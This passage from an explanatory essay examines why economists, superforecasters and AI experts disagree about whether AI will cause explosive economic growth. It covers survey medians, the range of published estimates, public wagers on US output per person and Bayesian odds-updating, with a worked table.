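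To explain their forecasts, some of the economists cited base rates, the decades that earlier general-purpose technologies took to raise productivity, and the fact that no developed country had sustained double-digit growth. Others mentioned ageing populations and shortages of chips and energy. The extra percentage point of growth they predict is about the size of the boosts from electricity and broadband. It is also close to Britain's rise of 0.95 points during the Industrial Revolution, so it fits two of the three reference classes if the British rise is added to current growth in percentage points.

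Medians give little information about extreme outcomes. A forecaster could put the chance of explosive growth at 25%, as the AI experts in the tournament did, and still have a median growth forecast of 2.5%. For the rapid scenario, the economists' 80% range for growth in 2050 was 1% to 7%, which leaves about a 10% chance of higher growth. They gave that scenario a 14% chance, so it adds about 1.4 percentage points to the overall probability of growth above 7%. The total should be higher, because AI could also reach the capabilities in that scenario after 2030.

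Karger and colleagues then found that the differences between experts' long-run forecasts came more from expecting different effects at the same level of AI progress than from expecting different AI progress. Cunningham had argued the opposite, that people disagree mainly about how fast capabilities will improve.

A more recent example supports Karger and colleagues. The survey closed in February 2026, and by September Moll and Imas wrote that the explosion in capabilities that technologists had predicted was already happening. Accepting the technologists' view of AI itself raised their baseline growth forecast only to 4% to 5%.

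### From 0.07 to 30 percentage points

Published estimates vary far more than the survey medians. Those in Cunningham's collection, dated 2023 to 2025, range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of added growth a year. Added to baseline growth of 2% a year for ten years, the lowest estimate would make output less than 1% larger than it would otherwise be, and the highest would make it 13 times as large.

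The range is wide partly because the estimates measure different things. The 0.07 is the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate for American total factor productivity over ten years, assuming firms can profitably automate fewer than 5% of tasks in that time. The 30 comes from GATE, a model by the research group Epoch. It is the total growth rate of the world economy by 2035 under the default settings, not an addition to normal growth. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he does not expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years.

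Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's estimate of 18 points is also a total growth rate, and it applies only if machines can do all work within 20 years. Most of the estimates below two points assume that AI will affect a limited share of today's tasks. Many of the economists and technologists in the collection are therefore answering different questions, and some might agree if they answered the same one. Erdil and Besiroglu, for instance, give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100, assuming someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

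### Bets on fast growth

Both sides of a bet on fast growth must agree on one definition of it. Moll proposed such a bet on the social network X in August 2026, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The fast-growth side wins if US real output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak. That peak must be at least a year old, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. AI systems don't count as people, even if official statistics later include them in the population.

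The philosopher William MacAskill bet $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 against MacAskill, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000 against Albanie and Cohen. All amounts rise with inflation.

At these four-to-one odds, the bet breaks even if the chance of fast growth is 20%, because MacAskill would then have a one-in-five chance of winning $40,000 and a four-in-five chance of losing $10,000. Presumably the fast-growth side thinks the chance is higher and the other side thinks it is lower, so 20% lies between their estimates and need not be either side's forecast.

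Taking the fast side of the bet still implies a much higher probability of fast growth than AI experts gave in 2022. If the experts' 25% were spread evenly over the years to 2100, less than 3% would fall in a period as long as the bet's. The experts were asked about the whole world, where fast growth is harder to achieve than in one country, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

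Even Anthropic's extreme scenario might not meet the threshold. Growth in that scenario reaches 15.4% a year by 2030. If the US population were growing by 0.5% a year, output per person would rise by about 14.8%, just below what the fast side needs to win. When the figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the contract uses the government's third estimate for the quarter to decide the outcome.

The group of bettors may have grown since August. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reported that Moll stood to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side while Hanson backed Moll's. The written terms from August give the same odds but don't include Patel or Hanson. Backing Moll would be consistent with Hanson's model of growth eras, which gives no reliable date for the next era.

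An earlier bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders covers the world economy and runs longer. *Explosive Growth Bet* records that Barnett wins if either gross world product or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by January 2043. The energy condition matters because energy use is easier to measure than the output of an economy full of new kinds of goods.

### Why debate changes few minds

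Since debating Besiroglu in 2023, Clancy has seen both sides repeat the same arguments about bottlenecks, slow adoption and the limits of intelligence. The explanation given in Asterisk is that these arguments are weak, and people should change their starting beliefs only as far as new evidence requires. Clancy thinks starting beliefs about growth come from "a lifetime of evidence", hardly any of it about AI.

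Jones and Tonetti's economic simulations produce explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so forecasters who expect either outcome can cite a result that supports them and have little reason to change their views.

Probability theory shows how far a given piece of evidence should move someone. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

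new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it would be if explosive growth were coming than if it were not. Suppose both groups in the tournament saw evidence that was three times more likely if explosive growth were coming. A superforecaster who gives explosive growth a 2.5% probability starts with odds of 0.025 ÷ 0.975, or about 0.026. Tripling those odds gives 0.077, a probability of about 7%. An AI expert who starts at 25% has odds of one to three, and tripling them gives even odds, or 50%.

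| Strength of the evidence | Superforecaster, starting at 2.5% | AI expert, starting at 25% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third (evidence against) | 0.9% | 10% | 9 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 2.5% | 25% | 22.5 |
| 3 | 7% | 50% | 43 |
| 10 | 20% | 77% | 57 |
| 100 | 72% | 97% | 25 |

Fairly good evidence for explosive growth therefore widens the gap between the two forecasts in percentage points, before very strong evidence narrows it. This can happen even if both forecasters reason correctly. The superforecaster would need evidence 39 times more likely with explosive growth than without it to reach 50%.

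Different starting beliefs can't fully explain the tournament results, though. The superforecasters' median fell from 5% to 2.5%, which means they treated the debate as evidence that roughly halved the odds of explosive growth. If the AI experts had judged the same arguments in the same way, their median would have fallen from 25% to about 14%, but it stayed at 25%. The groups must also have disagreed about how good the arguments were, unless they found different arguments persuasive or preferred round numbers.

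Others think the disagreement has more specific causes than differences in life experience. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* attributes it largely to economists treating bottlenecks in production as serious constraints, which fits the finding that experts differ mainly over economic effects. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the range of forecasts to three assumptions and argues that people can already test the predictions that follow from each.

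Karger and colleagues also found that forecasts differed more within each group than between groups, which casts doubt on the idea of two opposing camps. Knowing that someone is an economist or works at an AI company is a poor guide to that person's forecast. The divide looks sharper in the tournament and in Cunningham's collection, perhaps because people with strong views are more likely to publish a forecast.

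If Clancy is right that the arguments are weak, stronger evidence is most likely to come from growth itself. A few more years near 2% should only slightly lower anyone's estimate of the chance of explosive growth, because growth could stay ordinary for decades before an explosion, as in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation. But a year of 8% growth in the United States, outside a recovery, would be hard to explain if the modern trend were continuing, and should raise a superforecaster's estimate a lot.
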